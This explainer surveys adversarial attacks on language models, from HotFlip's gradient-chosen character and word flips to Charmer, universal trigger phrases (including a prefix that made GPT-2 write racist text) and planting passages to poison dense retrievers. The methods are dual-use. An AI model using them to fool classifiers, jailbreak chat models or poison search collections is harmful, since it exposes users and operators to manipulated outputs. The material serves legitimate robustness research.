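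The average numbers of character changes include only attacks that removed the word, regardless of how the rest of the translation changed. Excluding failed attacks probably understates the gradient's advantage. If random edits succeeded mainly on easier sentences, their average leaves out the harder ones, where they would have needed more changes.

The loss doesn't reward the attacker for preserving the other words, so the rest of the translation stays intact mainly because the attack makes few edits. Ebrahimi suggests that the attention mechanism also helps. Attention lets the system focus on particular source words as it produces each word of the translation, so damage to one source word often affects only one translated word.

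### Putting another word in its place

In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the word $t'$ that replaces the original one in the translation, and maximises $-J(x, y_{t'})$ to make $t'$ more probable. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search of width 5, with the same limit of 20% of the characters. They measured success in the same way, except that the perfect translation contains the new word in place of the old one.

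Forcing a model to produce a chosen wrong output is much harder in translation than in classification. The news classifier has only three wrong classes, but the translation systems have vocabularies of 49,000 to 69,000 English words, most of them very unlikely at any given point in a sentence. The main test therefore used the system's second-ranked word at that point as the target. The gradient-based attack again did much better than random edits, though both succeeded less often than when they only had to remove a word. When the target was the 100th most likely word, the success rate was less than a tenth of the rate for the second.

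The second most likely word can be close in meaning to the original. In one sentence, swapping two letters of the German word for "system" changed the translation from "no place in this system" to "no place in this scheme", which does little harm. But opposites tend to appear in the same contexts, so the second most likely word can also reverse the meaning. Another attack changed a description of autism from "very rare" to "very common", although it also made the translation repeat the word "very".

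Some attacks preserved the rest of the sentence exactly. One replaced "feminist" with "ruin" and had a ratio of 1.00. An attack that aimed for the 100th most likely word replaced "competition" with "throwaway" and reached 0.70, but it had to alter the German word so heavily that a reader could not recognise it. The test with crowd workers covered only news stories with a budget of 10%, so it does not show whether German readers would understand sentences like this one.

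### When untargeted damage is a useful test

Untargeted tests work poorly for comparing attacks on brittle models, because they can distinguish a good attack from a bad one only if the bad one leaves the model mostly working. The AG's News test was also untargeted, since any wrong class counted as a success, but random typos left most labels unchanged, so the gradient-based attack still had a very large advantage.

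A similar pattern appears in language models. Besides the loss, *How Perturbations Propagate* measures how much a model's generated text changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, when its input is altered. With up to 5% of GPT-2's input tokens replaced, gradient-chosen tokens scored 0.25 and random tokens at the same positions scored 0.18. At 30%, the scores were 0.64 and 0.57, so the gradient's relative advantage fell from about 39% to 12%. The absolute gap stayed at about 0.07 in GPT-2 but shrank in the other five models.

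Many translation systems have become less brittle since 2018. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared OPUS, a family of small systems that each translate one language pair, with three larger models: NLLB, a translation system for 202 languages; TowerInstruct, a language model tuned for translation; and GPT-3.5, an earlier general-purpose model from OpenAI. The table gives their German-to-English scores on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. The last two columns give estimates of how many points each system would lose if every word contained one typo.

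| System | Score on clean text | Loss from swapped letters | Loss from neighbouring keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 88.24 | 65.80 | 64.46 |
| NLLB | 89.31 | 18.20 | 20.17 |
| TowerInstruct | 89.62 | 28.54 | 29.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.64 | 4.36 | 9.17 |

The four systems are nearly equal on clean text, but typos sharply reduce OPUS's translation quality and hardly affect GPT-3.5's. None of the open models was trained specifically to be robust, and size and the number of languages don't fully explain the difference either. On French, Peters and Martins found that M2M, a multilingual system with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much quality as OPUS, while an NLLB model of similar size did about as well as the larger NLLB.

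Typos still do some harm. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters on text with realistic typing errors. Its translation score fell from 35.35 with one typo for every ten words to 29.68 with seven. When the errors ignored the keyboard layout, it fell from 35.47 to 24.21. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because they have seen similar ones in training. Both studies used typos chosen without gradients, so they don't measure the worst an attacker could do to these models. But because random typos no longer ruin the output, a gradient-based attack would have more room to show an advantage over them.

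## Changing whole words and subword tokens

HotFlip's formula is the same for words as for letters, with a vocabulary in place of the alphabet. People can usually read a sentence with a few wrong letters, but replacing a whole word can change what the sentence means. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" reverses the opinion, so a sentiment classifier should change its label, and the attack has not exposed an error. The loss only compares the model's output with the original label, so HotFlip's estimate tends to favour this kind of replacement. An attack on words therefore needs separate rules about which replacements to allow.

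### HotFlip's rules for words

Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a word flip only under these conditions:

- The cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings is above 0.8.
- The two words are the same part of speech.
- The original word is not a stop word, meaning a very common word such as "the" or "of".
- The two words are not forms of the same lexeme, as "run" and "ran" are.

The last two conditions are mainly meant to keep the sentence grammatical. The attack targeted a convolutional network trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. With one or two flips per sentence, the attack produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences the network had labelled correctly.

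Some of these examples made a positive word stronger in a negative review. One reviewer called "Enigma" "a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable", and changing "good" to "terrific" made the network label the sentence positive. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples are too rare to threaten a word-level model much. The character attack on news stories succeeded far more often, but most of its successes needed more than two edits. The word attack also had far fewer replacements to choose from, and there is no figure for how often it would succeed without the rules.

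The rules still allow some bad replacements. Another published example changes "exudes" to "infuses" in a sentence about an actor who "exudes none of the charm" that the film needs, which produces very unnatural English.

Requiring similar embeddings also makes the estimate more accurate. If two embeddings have length 1 and cosine similarity $c$, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$. This is 1.41 for unrelated words, whose similarity is 0, and at most 0.63 for words that pass the 0.8 threshold. Since the error grows roughly with the square of the distance, the threshold cuts it by about four fifths. It also lowers the largest possible estimate by a little more than half, so the attacker gets weaker flips.

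### Testing whether a translation attack preserves meaning

An attack on a translation system has the same problem, since a sentence with a new meaning should get a new translation. Michel and colleagues proposed that an attack should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the translation. Let $x$ be the source sentence, $\hat{x}$ the altered one, $y$ a human translation of $x$, and $y_M$ and $\hat{y}_M$ the system's translations before and after the attack. With a similarity score $s$ between 0 and 1, the relative damage to the translation is

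$$d_{\text{tgt}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s(y, y_M) - s(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s(y, y_M)}\right),$$

and the attack succeeds if

$$s(x, \hat{x}) + d_{\text{tgt}} > 1 .$$

The condition is equivalent to $d_{\text{tgt}} > 1 - s(x, \hat{x})$, which means that the translation has lost more than the source has. In one French example, typos in three words left a source similarity of 0.81 but reduced the translation to a meaningless fragment, with damage of 0.84. The two values add up to 1.65, well above the threshold of 1.

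The test needs a similarity score that agrees with human judgement. Michel and colleagues had people rate 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences, and 1,200 pairs of English translations, from 0 for a completely different meaning to 5 for the same meaning in well-formed language. They compared the ratings with three automatic scores. chrF, which measures overlap between short runs of characters, matched the ratings most closely. Its correlation with them was 0.586 for French and 0.497 for English, while BLEU's was 0.415 and 0.357.

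These correlations are moderate, and chrF can be inaccurate for individual sentences. After typos in "C'était en Juillet 1969", the system's translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The new translation lost the month, but chrF showed no damage, probably because the human translation also began with "This is".

The attack itself used HotFlip's estimate to replace three words per sentence, with a different loss:

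$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_t \log\bigl(1 - p(y_t \mid \hat{x}, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\bigr).$$

The usual loss, $-\log p$, keeps growing as a word becomes less probable, so an attacker can raise it by making one bad prediction even worse. The term $\log(1-p)$ levels off at 0 as $p$ falls and is steepest where $p$ is near 1, so an attack that follows its gradient focuses on words that the system still translates confidently.

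Michel and colleagues compared an unconstrained attack with two constrained ones. The nearest-neighbour attack could replace a word only with one of the ten words closest to it in the embedding space. The letter-swap attack swapped adjacent letters inside a word and had to produce a word outside the vocabulary. If no swap worked, it repeated the last letter. The table gives results for French-to-English LSTM systems on a scale of 0 to 100, so an attack succeeds on average if its two scores total more than 100.

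| Attack | Source similarity, word model | Damage to translation, word model | Source similarity, subword model | Damage to translation, subword model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 74.29 | 25.59 | 73.57 | 26.96 |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.62 | 15.22 | 78.03 | 17.12 |
| Letter swaps | 86.62 | 23.60 | 87.98 | 19.75 |

The unconstrained attack damaged the source about as much as the translation. The nearest-neighbour attack preserved slightly more of the source but did much less damage to the translation, though the gap was smaller on Transformers, a newer type of network. Only letter swaps had an average total above 100 for all the languages and systems tested. The word model maps every misspelling to the same unknown word, so a swap in effect deletes the word from the system's input, while a reader can still recognise it.

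chrF favours letter swaps because a swap leaves most short runs of characters intact. On METEOR, which takes synonyms into account, the nearest-neighbour sentences scored as closer to the originals for Czech and German. chrF also correlated least with the human ratings on letter swaps, at 0.383, compared with 0.606 on nearest neighbours. The ranking of the two constraints is therefore less certain than the finding that unconstrained substitution often changes the meaning.

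These constraints matter for training too. Michel and colleagues trained word-based systems on altered sentences paired with the original translations. An unconstrained substitution often changes what the sentence means, so the original translation is no longer correct. When the French system trained only on unconstrained substitutions, its chrF score on normal text fell from 55.67 to 53.39, and the damage from letter swaps rose slightly, from 23.60 to 25.67. Training only on letter swaps left the score on normal text at 55.60 and reduced the damage to 15.72. Mixing in equal amounts of normal text removed nearly all of the loss on normal text, but unconstrained training still gave no protection against letter swaps. The robustness test used only letter swaps, so it doesn't show whether training on them helps against other attacks.

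### How often word attacks change the meaning

Later word-level attacks used similar rules, and readers often disagreed with the label that the attack was supposed to preserve. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people reviews altered by nine attacks. The participants identified the correct sentiment in 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. They suspected that a computer had changed 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals.

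Readers' accuracy varied widely between attacks. On texts altered by BAE and CLARE, they chose the correct label only 55.4% of the time, close to chance. Both attacks take replacements from a language model that predicts which words fit the context, and "bad" fits almost anywhere that "good" does. TextFooler chooses among words with similar embeddings and checks the similarity of the whole sentence. Readers labeled its texts correctly 85.9% of the time, not significantly below their accuracy on the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included texts with up to 40% of their words changed, so their averages don't describe a typical attack. However, they found no link between the number of changed words and readers' accuracy.

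In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 substitutions by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense the text used. Another 75.4% were synonyms of the word in a different sense, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it".

An attack can preserve the label without finding a true synonym. "Terrific" is stronger than "good", but both are praise. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers still labelled 74.8% of the PWWS texts correctly. The strict count of synonyms therefore overstates how many examples are invalid for sentiment classification, though it fairly measures how much the wording has drifted.

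Chiang and Lee also tested whether a threshold on embedding similarity, like HotFlip's, can separate valid replacements from invalid ones. They used existing embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart, and a score on which 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The threshold scored 0.980 at separating synonyms from opposites, but only 0.627 at separating synonyms that fit the word's sense from those that don't. It scored 0.433 at separating synonyms from other forms of the same word, because those forms were usually closer to the original. HotFlip excludes such forms by banning replacements with the same lexeme, but none of its rules checks the sense of a word.

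Comparing whole sentences did not solve the problem. Chiang and Lee found that the Universal Sentence Encoder, which many attacks use to check meaning, gave nearly the same similarity scores whether they replaced words with synonyms or with opposites. Researchers now also use language models as judges. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people checked such a judge on 150 examples. Their agreement with it on whether two texts meant the same was 0.680 and 0.639 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That agreement is substantial, but a search could still find sentences that fool both the judge and the target model.

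### Why a letter has no gradient in a subword model

Most current language models take subword tokens as input, and HotFlip's formula still works for replacing one token with another. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies the formula unchanged to a language model's written reasoning, to make that text less useful for training a copycat model. The loss is the copycat's error on a test after it trains on the text.

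Changing a letter, however, can change how a word is split into tokens. Suppose a vocabulary contains "movie" as a single token but splits the misspelling "mpvie" into "mp", "vi" and "e", so the typo replaces one token with three. The one-hot gradient has an entry for replacing "movie" with any other single token, but no entry for replacing the "o" inside it.

If an attacker treated the typo as a chain of flips, as HotFlip treats an insertion, the chain would run to the end of the text, because the extra tokens push back everything after them. In HotFlip's character model, the chain stops at the end of the word. If "movie" is the fifth of 30 tokens and the typo adds two, the contents of positions 5 through 32 all change, which makes a chain of 28 flips. The linear estimate would then count every later word as replaced, although the text after the typo is the same.

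Some typos, such as changing "cat" to "car", leave a word as a single token, so the gradient can estimate their effect. But the result is usually another real word, and HotFlip's character attack excluded such changes to protect the meaning.

Michel and colleagues worked around the problem by computing the attack on the original tokens, joining the altered tokens into text, and tokenizing the text again. The system may then receive different tokens from the ones scored in the estimate. They left this mismatch to future work.

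Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) found a way to keep using gradients in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*. Their attack uses gradients to find the most vulnerable words, splits those words into smaller tokens, and replaces some of the tokens with similar ones, which looks to a reader much like changing letters. It chooses the replacements with the Gumbel-softmax, a differentiable formula that produces random, nearly one-hot vectors. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) had used the same formula in an attack called GBDA, which learns a probability for every token at every position instead of making one flip at a time.

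### Charmer: choosing letters by querying the model

Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoided the problem in 2024 by not using the gradient. Their attack, Charmer, is the search described earlier. It tests each position in the text by putting a space there, then tries the full alphabet only at the 20 positions where the loss was highest. It makes the best edit it finds and repeats the search until the model's label is wrong. Charmer runs the whole model on each edited text, so the tokenizer splits every candidate correctly.

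The loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so the attack has succeeded once the loss is above 0. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, each edit takes 401 forward passes to find the best 20 places and another 20 × 71 = 1,420 to try the characters there. A faster version keeps only the best place and takes 472 passes in total.

The table compares Charmer with other attacks on BERT classifiers. TextGrad is a gradient-based attack on tokens, and TextFooler chooses word replacements by querying the model. The number of edits is the average number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original text into the altered one.

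| Attack | Success, AG's News | Edits, AG's News | Success, SST | Edits, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 42.09% | 17.76 | 83.37% | 12.20 |
| TextGrad | 85.85% | 55.38 | 94.04% | 21.61 |
| TextFooler | 78.98% | 53.18 | 95.16% | 17.17 |
| Liu and colleagues | 86.72% | 15.71 | 72.92% | 8.55 |
| Charmer, fast version | 95.86% | 4.85 | 100% | 1.74 |
| Charmer | 98.51% | 3.68 | 100% | 1.47 |

Charmer succeeds most often and makes by far the fewest edits. Counting edits in characters puts word attacks at a disadvantage, because replacing one six-letter word can count as six edits. But the attack by Liu and colleagues, which also imitates changes to letters, needed four times as many edits as Charmer on AG's News and took about 20 times as long. Charmer took 8.7 seconds per text there, about the same as TextGrad. On Llama 2-Chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters that was prompted to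 classify SST sentences, Charmer's fast version succeeded on 95.47% of the sentences with an average of 2.55 edits, while TextFooler succeeded on 85.79%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried a gradient-based version of Charmer. It gives each candidate sentence $i$ a weight $u_i$, feeds the model the weighted average of the sentences' embeddings, $\sum_i u_i E^{(i)}$, and adjusts the weights to raise the loss. The candidate with the largest weight becomes the attack. On AG's News, the gradient-based version lowered the success rate from 98.51% to 86.94%, doubled the number of edits to 7.33, and saved only 0.6 seconds per text.

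This version amounts to a one-hot gradient over whole sentences. The derivative for $u_i$ is the dot product of the candidate's embeddings and the gradient at the averaged input. The method covers edits that change how the text splits into tokens, because the tokenizer has already split each candidate. But if an edit adds a token, the embeddings after it no longer line up with those of the other candidates, and the average mixes unrelated words. This may be one reason the gradient was a poor guide.

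Charmer's success rate is more certain than how well it preserves meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which Chiang and Lee had found could not distinguish synonyms from opposites. Charmer also has no rule against creating real words, so it could change "not" to "now". In their later work on training, *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues forbade edits that create new English words.

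Spelling correctors stop Charmer only when the attacker's edits are tightly restricted. Earlier tests of these defences assumed that an attacker would leave a word's first and last letters alone, avoid words of fewer than four letters, change each word at most once, and use only lowercase letters. Under these rules, one defence cut Charmer's success rate on SST to 0.96%. When Charmer could also use other characters but still followed the other three rules, it succeeded 98.09% of the time.

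Charmer's altered texts transfer poorly to other models. Their highest success rate on a model that Charmer had not queried was 55.48%, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On AG's News, the rate never exceeded 9.77%. Charmer can attack a model without access to its parameters, but it has to query that model thousands of times.

### Models that read bytes

A model that reads single bytes has no tokenizer, so replacing one byte with another leaves every other position unchanged, and HotFlip's formula applies directly. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting Qwen3.8-27B, a subword model with 27 billion parameters, into such a model. The converted model has a vocabulary of 256 symbols, whose embeddings were already in the original model's table. For a text of 200 bytes, one gradient computation scores all 200 × 255 = 51,000 possible flips.

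In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte, but most Chinese characters take three. Flipping one byte of a Chinese character gives either a different, possibly unrelated character or invalid text. An attack would have to filter these out. The effect of an insertion would also be harder to estimate than in HotFlip's character model, because without separate slots for each word, an insertion shifts all the bytes that follow.

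Many byte-level models group bytes into chunks to shorten the sequence. According to *One Byte, One Token*, the boundaries may come at fixed intervals, at spaces, at points where the next byte is hard to predict, or wherever the model has learned to put them. A flip can move a boundary under all of these methods except fixed intervals, and the gradient would generally miss the sudden change in grouping. So although these models have a gradient for every byte, it may be unreliable for flips near a boundary.

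In several recent comparisons, byte-level models handled altered text better than subword models. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) tested programming models with 7 billion parameters. Changing the prompts reduced the share of problems solved from 32.9% to 14.9% for the subword model and from 26.2% to 18.7% for the byte-level model. The biggest difference came from changes to spacing and indentation, which alter how a tokenizer splits code.

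Training on altered text doesn't always let a subword model catch up with a byte-level one. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) trained a subword Llama model and a byte-level version of it on altered text from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage. When the text had a space after every character, the subword model's accuracy stayed at 46.59% after ten passes through the training data, while the byte-level model's rose from 48.78% to 56.07%. In *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), a new byte-level design averaged 29.00% on normal and altered HellaSwag text, against 27.73% for a Transformer. Guessing among the four endings would give 25%, so this result is weak evidence about robustness.

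All these tests used preset changes, such as deleted letters or random capitals, not changes chosen using gradients. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a model that combines bytes into words, much as the first classifier HotFlip attacked combined letters. That classifier also withstood random typos but not those chosen using gradients, so the newer models could have the same weakness.

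A mathematical guarantee can rule out such a weakness because it covers every edit, including those no attack has found. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained small convolutional classifiers whose output provably changes by only a limited amount with each character edit. On AG's News, they guaranteed a correct label for 38.80% of stories after any single edit and for 13.93% after any two.

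## Phrases that work on many inputs

The attacks described so far tailor their changes to one text, so an attacker has to run a new search for every text. An attacker can also use the same gradient estimate to find one phrase that causes the same error when added to almost any input. Wallace and colleagues called such a phrase a universal trigger. Once someone has found a trigger, anyone can use it without computing gradients or having access to the model's parameters.

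### Averaging the gradient over a batch

Suppose an attacker puts the same trigger $t$ in front of $B$ different texts $x_1, \ldots, x_B$ and wants the model to give all of them the wrong label $\tilde{y}$. The quantity to minimise is the average loss against that label,

$$\bar{J}(t) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{j=1}^{B} J(t \oplus x_j, \tilde{y}),$$

where $\oplus$ means joining the two texts. Replacing word $a$ with word $b$ at position $i$ of the trigger moves the same embedding by $e_b - e_a$ in every text. The gradient $g_i^{(j)}$ at that position differs from text to text, because the words after the trigger differ. The estimated change in the average loss is

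$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_{j=1}^{B} (e_b - e_a)^\top g_i^{(j)} = (e_b - e_a)^\top \bar{g}_i ,$$

where $\bar{g}_i$ is the average of the $B$ gradients. The attacker can therefore average the gradients first and then score the whole vocabulary once. A larger batch needs more forward and backward passes, but ranking the words takes no longer.

In an invented example with three texts and two-number embeddings, the gradients at the trigger position are (−3, −1), (2, −1) and (2, −1). Word A would move the embedding by (1, 0) and word B by (0, 1). For the first text alone, A is better because its estimated change in loss is −3, compared with −1 for B. But A raises the loss by 2 on each of the other texts, so its average is +0.33, while B lowers the loss by 1 on all three. The averaged gradient, (0.33, −1), gives the same two averages directly.

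The loss $-\log p(\tilde{y})$ also helps the search because it is nearly flat for texts that the model already labels as the attacker wants. The averaged gradient therefore comes mostly from the texts on which the trigger does not yet work.

### How the search builds a trigger

Wallace and colleagues start with a trigger that repeats the word "the", or the letter "a" when the model works on characters or subword tokens. The search then repeats these steps:

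1. Put the current trigger in front of every text in a batch and compute the averaged gradient at each trigger position.
2. Shortlist the words with the lowest estimated loss at each position, usually 20 to 40 of them.
3. Go through the positions from left to right, run the model on the shortlisted words, and keep the triggers with the lowest true loss on the batch.

The starting words made little difference. Several random starts ended with similar losses, which suggests that many effective triggers exist. A longer shortlist greatly improved results on a sentiment classifier. A wider beam hardly helped with classification but helped considerably against a model that answers questions about a paragraph.

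For models that use subword tokens, Wallace and colleagues converted the trigger back to text and retokenized it after each replacement. Changes in tokenization rarely affected the search because their triggers had only a few tokens.

Adding the three words "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank cut an LSTM classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word lowered accuracy to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%. The search excluded words that express an opinion, since putting "awful" in front of a review might change its meaning.

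HotFlip's word attack fooled a different classifier on only 2% of sentences from the same dataset, but it could only replace words with similar ones, whereas a trigger can be nonsense. The trigger leaves the original review intact, so a reader can still tell whether the reviewer liked the film, but would notice the odd words at the start.

### One word against entailment models

The largest effect was on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each example in the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) has a premise and a hypothesis. The correct label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral otherwise. Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the hypothesis. To find the word, they averaged gradients over examples and two models, ESIM and DA. They left a third model, a version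 of DA with different word embeddings, out of the search to test whether the words also worked on it. The table gives the models' accuracy with some of the words they found.

| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | Unseen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
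| Neutral | none | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |

A single trigger word makes all three models fail on nearly every entailment example, including the model not used in the search. "Nobody" is a debatable trigger because a reader might take it as negating the hypothesis, but "championship" does about as much damage without negating anything.

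The words work because of a bias in the dataset. Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word in the hypotheses goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{class})}.$$

The value is 0 if the word is equally common in every class and positive if it is more common in this one. "Nobody" had the highest value of any word for contradiction, and most of the other triggers ranked near the top for the label they caused. The models had learned to treat such words as evidence for a label regardless of the premise.

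An attacker who knows about this bias doesn't need the gradient. Wallace and colleagues chose "no", "tv" and "naked" only for their high values, and adding any one of them cut DA's accuracy on entailment examples to between 1.45% and 3.77%. The gradient search still helped reveal the bias, since it found the words without anyone counting them.

Contradiction examples were much harder to attack. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats many of the premise's words, and a fixed trigger can't repeat words from thousands of different premises. In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) offer another, compatible explanation: contradiction examples already contain more words that indicate the label, and these outweigh the trigger.

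Verma and Agarwal also tested triggers made with the old ESIM model on ELECTRA, a newer pretrained model. Accuracy on entailment examples fell from 90.23% to 25.78%. Random words from the dataset lowered it to 71.20%, so about 30% of the drop came from adding any word. On neutral examples, accuracy fell from 86.70% to 25.76% with triggers, but only to 83.98% with random words. The bias therefore also affected a newer model trained on the same data, although less severely.

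### Triggers for questions and open-ended text

For models that answer questions by selecting words from a paragraph, Wallace and colleagues put the desired wrong answer inside the trigger and searched only for the words around it. When the desired answer to every "where" question was "new york", the trigger succeeded on 46.7% of questions against the model used in the search, compared with 16.9% for "new york" alone.

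This trigger transferred poorly to three other models, with success rates between 5.9% and 9.4%. Averaging gradients over two copies of the original model, trained from different random starting points, raised the rate from 5.9% to 30.7% on one of the three and from 9.4% to 14.4% on another, but slightly lowered it on the third. A trigger can therefore overfit to one model, much as it can to one text, and averaging reduces the problem in both cases.

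The trigger also revealed that the original model answered "where" questions largely by choosing a phrase that looked like a place. When the researchers cut each question down to the single word "where", the attack succeeded every time.

Wallace and colleagues also found a six-token prefix that made the smallest GPT-2 model write explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples, and did the same to a larger GPT-2 model in 58 of 100. Researchers have since used related token searches to attack the safety training of chat models.

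### Using the ranking to write better prompts

The same search can find a phrase that makes a model wrong on many inputs or one that makes it right, depending only on the label it aims for. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the ranking to find prompts that bring out what a language model has already learned. It used BERT and RoBERTa, which are trained to fill in blanks in text. AutoPrompt adds a few trigger tokens and a blank to an input such as a film review, then gets the answer from the model's predictions for the blank.

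A label can correspond to several words. For sentiment, the method automatically picks a set of words $V_y$ for each label $y$, such as "marvelous" for positive, and adds up their probabilities:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{w \in V_y} p(\text{blank} = w \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The search shortlists the tokens $w$ with the highest $e_w^\top \nabla \log p(y \mid \text{prompt})$, where $y$ is now the correct label and the gradient is averaged over a batch. It then runs the model with each shortlisted token on a separate batch and keeps the best one. The model's parameters never change. The table gives accuracy on film reviews, with fully fine-tuned models for comparison.

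| Model | Hand-written prompt | AutoPrompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2% | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| RoBERTa | 85.2% | 91.4% | 96.7% |

The hand-written prompt was a single attempt ("this movie was", followed by the blank), while AutoPrompt's search used labelled training data and many settings. The comparison shows that the models had learned more about sentiment than that prompt brought out, but a person with the same data might also have found a better prompt.

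Shin and colleagues also tested BERT's recall of facts such as where a person was born. With AutoPrompt's prompts, BERT's top answer was correct 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best single prompts from an earlier method that collected and paraphrased sentences. AutoPrompt's prompts are rarely grammatical, but some are clearly relevant. For the position an athlete plays, the prompt included "striker", "baseman" and "defensive", which describe the question more precisely than the hand-written "plays in ... position".

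Some of the gain may not reflect knowledge of individual facts. Shin and colleagues did not let the search use proper nouns or the answers as trigger tokens, but they found that when the training data was unbalanced, prompts often just made the most common answer more likely. They also describe the greedy search as sometimes brittle. This fits the later result that ARCA, which averages gradients over several random tokens, found prompts more often than AutoPrompt.

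### Planting passages in a search system

A search over many inputs can also target dense retrievers, which match queries and passages by their vectors. If an attacker can add text to the collection, as anyone can on Wikipedia or Reddit, one planted passage might appear in the results for many queries. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) built this attack on HotFlip in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. Unlike a universal trigger, the planted passage works without changing what users type.

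The attacker groups known queries with similar vectors, then creates one 50-token passage for each group. The search starts from a random passage in the collection and replaces one token at a time to raise the passage's average similarity to the queries in the group. The success rate is the share of new queries that return at least one planted passage in the top 20 results.

When Li and colleagues reproduced this work in 2025, they cut the time for one passage from four hours to 15 minutes, mainly by attacking the average of the query vectors. This works because the average vector gives the same score as the separate queries. Let $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ be the query vectors and $E(a)$ the vector of the planted passage $a$. The retriever scores a match by the dot product of the two vectors, so

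$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j^\top E(a) = \bar{u}^\top E(a), \qquad \bar{u} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j .$$

For example, the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) have similarities of 3 and 1 to a passage with the vector (3, 1), an average of 2. The mean of the two queries, (0.5, 0.5), also has a similarity of 2 to it. The query vectors don't depend on the passage, so the program can compute their mean $\bar{u}$ in advance and needs only one gradient per step instead of one for each query. Processing candidates in batches also contributed to the speedup.

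A dense retriever processes queries and passages separately and combines them only in the final dot product. The search for a universal trigger can't use this shortcut because the network processes the trigger and the input together, so it has to be run on every combination.

The faster version was about as effective as the original. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches and 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The middle column comes from rerunning the original code.

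| Retriever | 10 passages, original code | 10 passages, faster version | 50 passages, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 97.2% | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| Contriever-MS | 84.0% | 82.5% | 95.4% |
| ANCE | 14.3% | 22.2% | 43.4% |
| DPR-mul | 7.0% | 11.3% | 31.5% |
| DPR-nq | 1.3% | 2.9% | 12.0% |

Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that a single passage succeeded on 0.5% of queries with Contriever-MS, but their own code gave 48.4% in the reproduction. Li and colleagues suspect a typo in the 2023 paper.

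With only one planted passage, the faster version was also less consistent. On Contriever, its success rate averaged 73.1% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 19.9 points, compared with 80.1% and 2.7 points for the original code. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to using a single gradient instead of summing many. But by the equation above, the two gradients point in the same direction for the same batch of queries, so the cause is probably another difference between the programs.

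### Why Contriever is so easy to fool

Ten adversarial passages are enough to get one retrieved for almost every query on Contriever, but for hardly any on DPR-nq. Li and colleagues attribute much of the variation between retrievers to the lengths of the passage vectors. The dot product used to score a passage equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A passage can therefore score highly if its vector is long, even if it points in a rather different direction from the query's.

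On ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments, Contriever's embeddings had an average length of 1.69 for ordinary passages and 8.51 for planted ones. If an ordinary relevant passage has a cosine of 0.8 with the query, a planted passage needs a cosine of only 0.16 to match its score at these lengths. In Dragon+, which resisted the attack better, the average lengths were 65.65 and 70.87, so the planted passage would need a cosine of 0.74. Li and colleagues compared lengths in only these two retrievers, so the explanation is plausible but not established for others.

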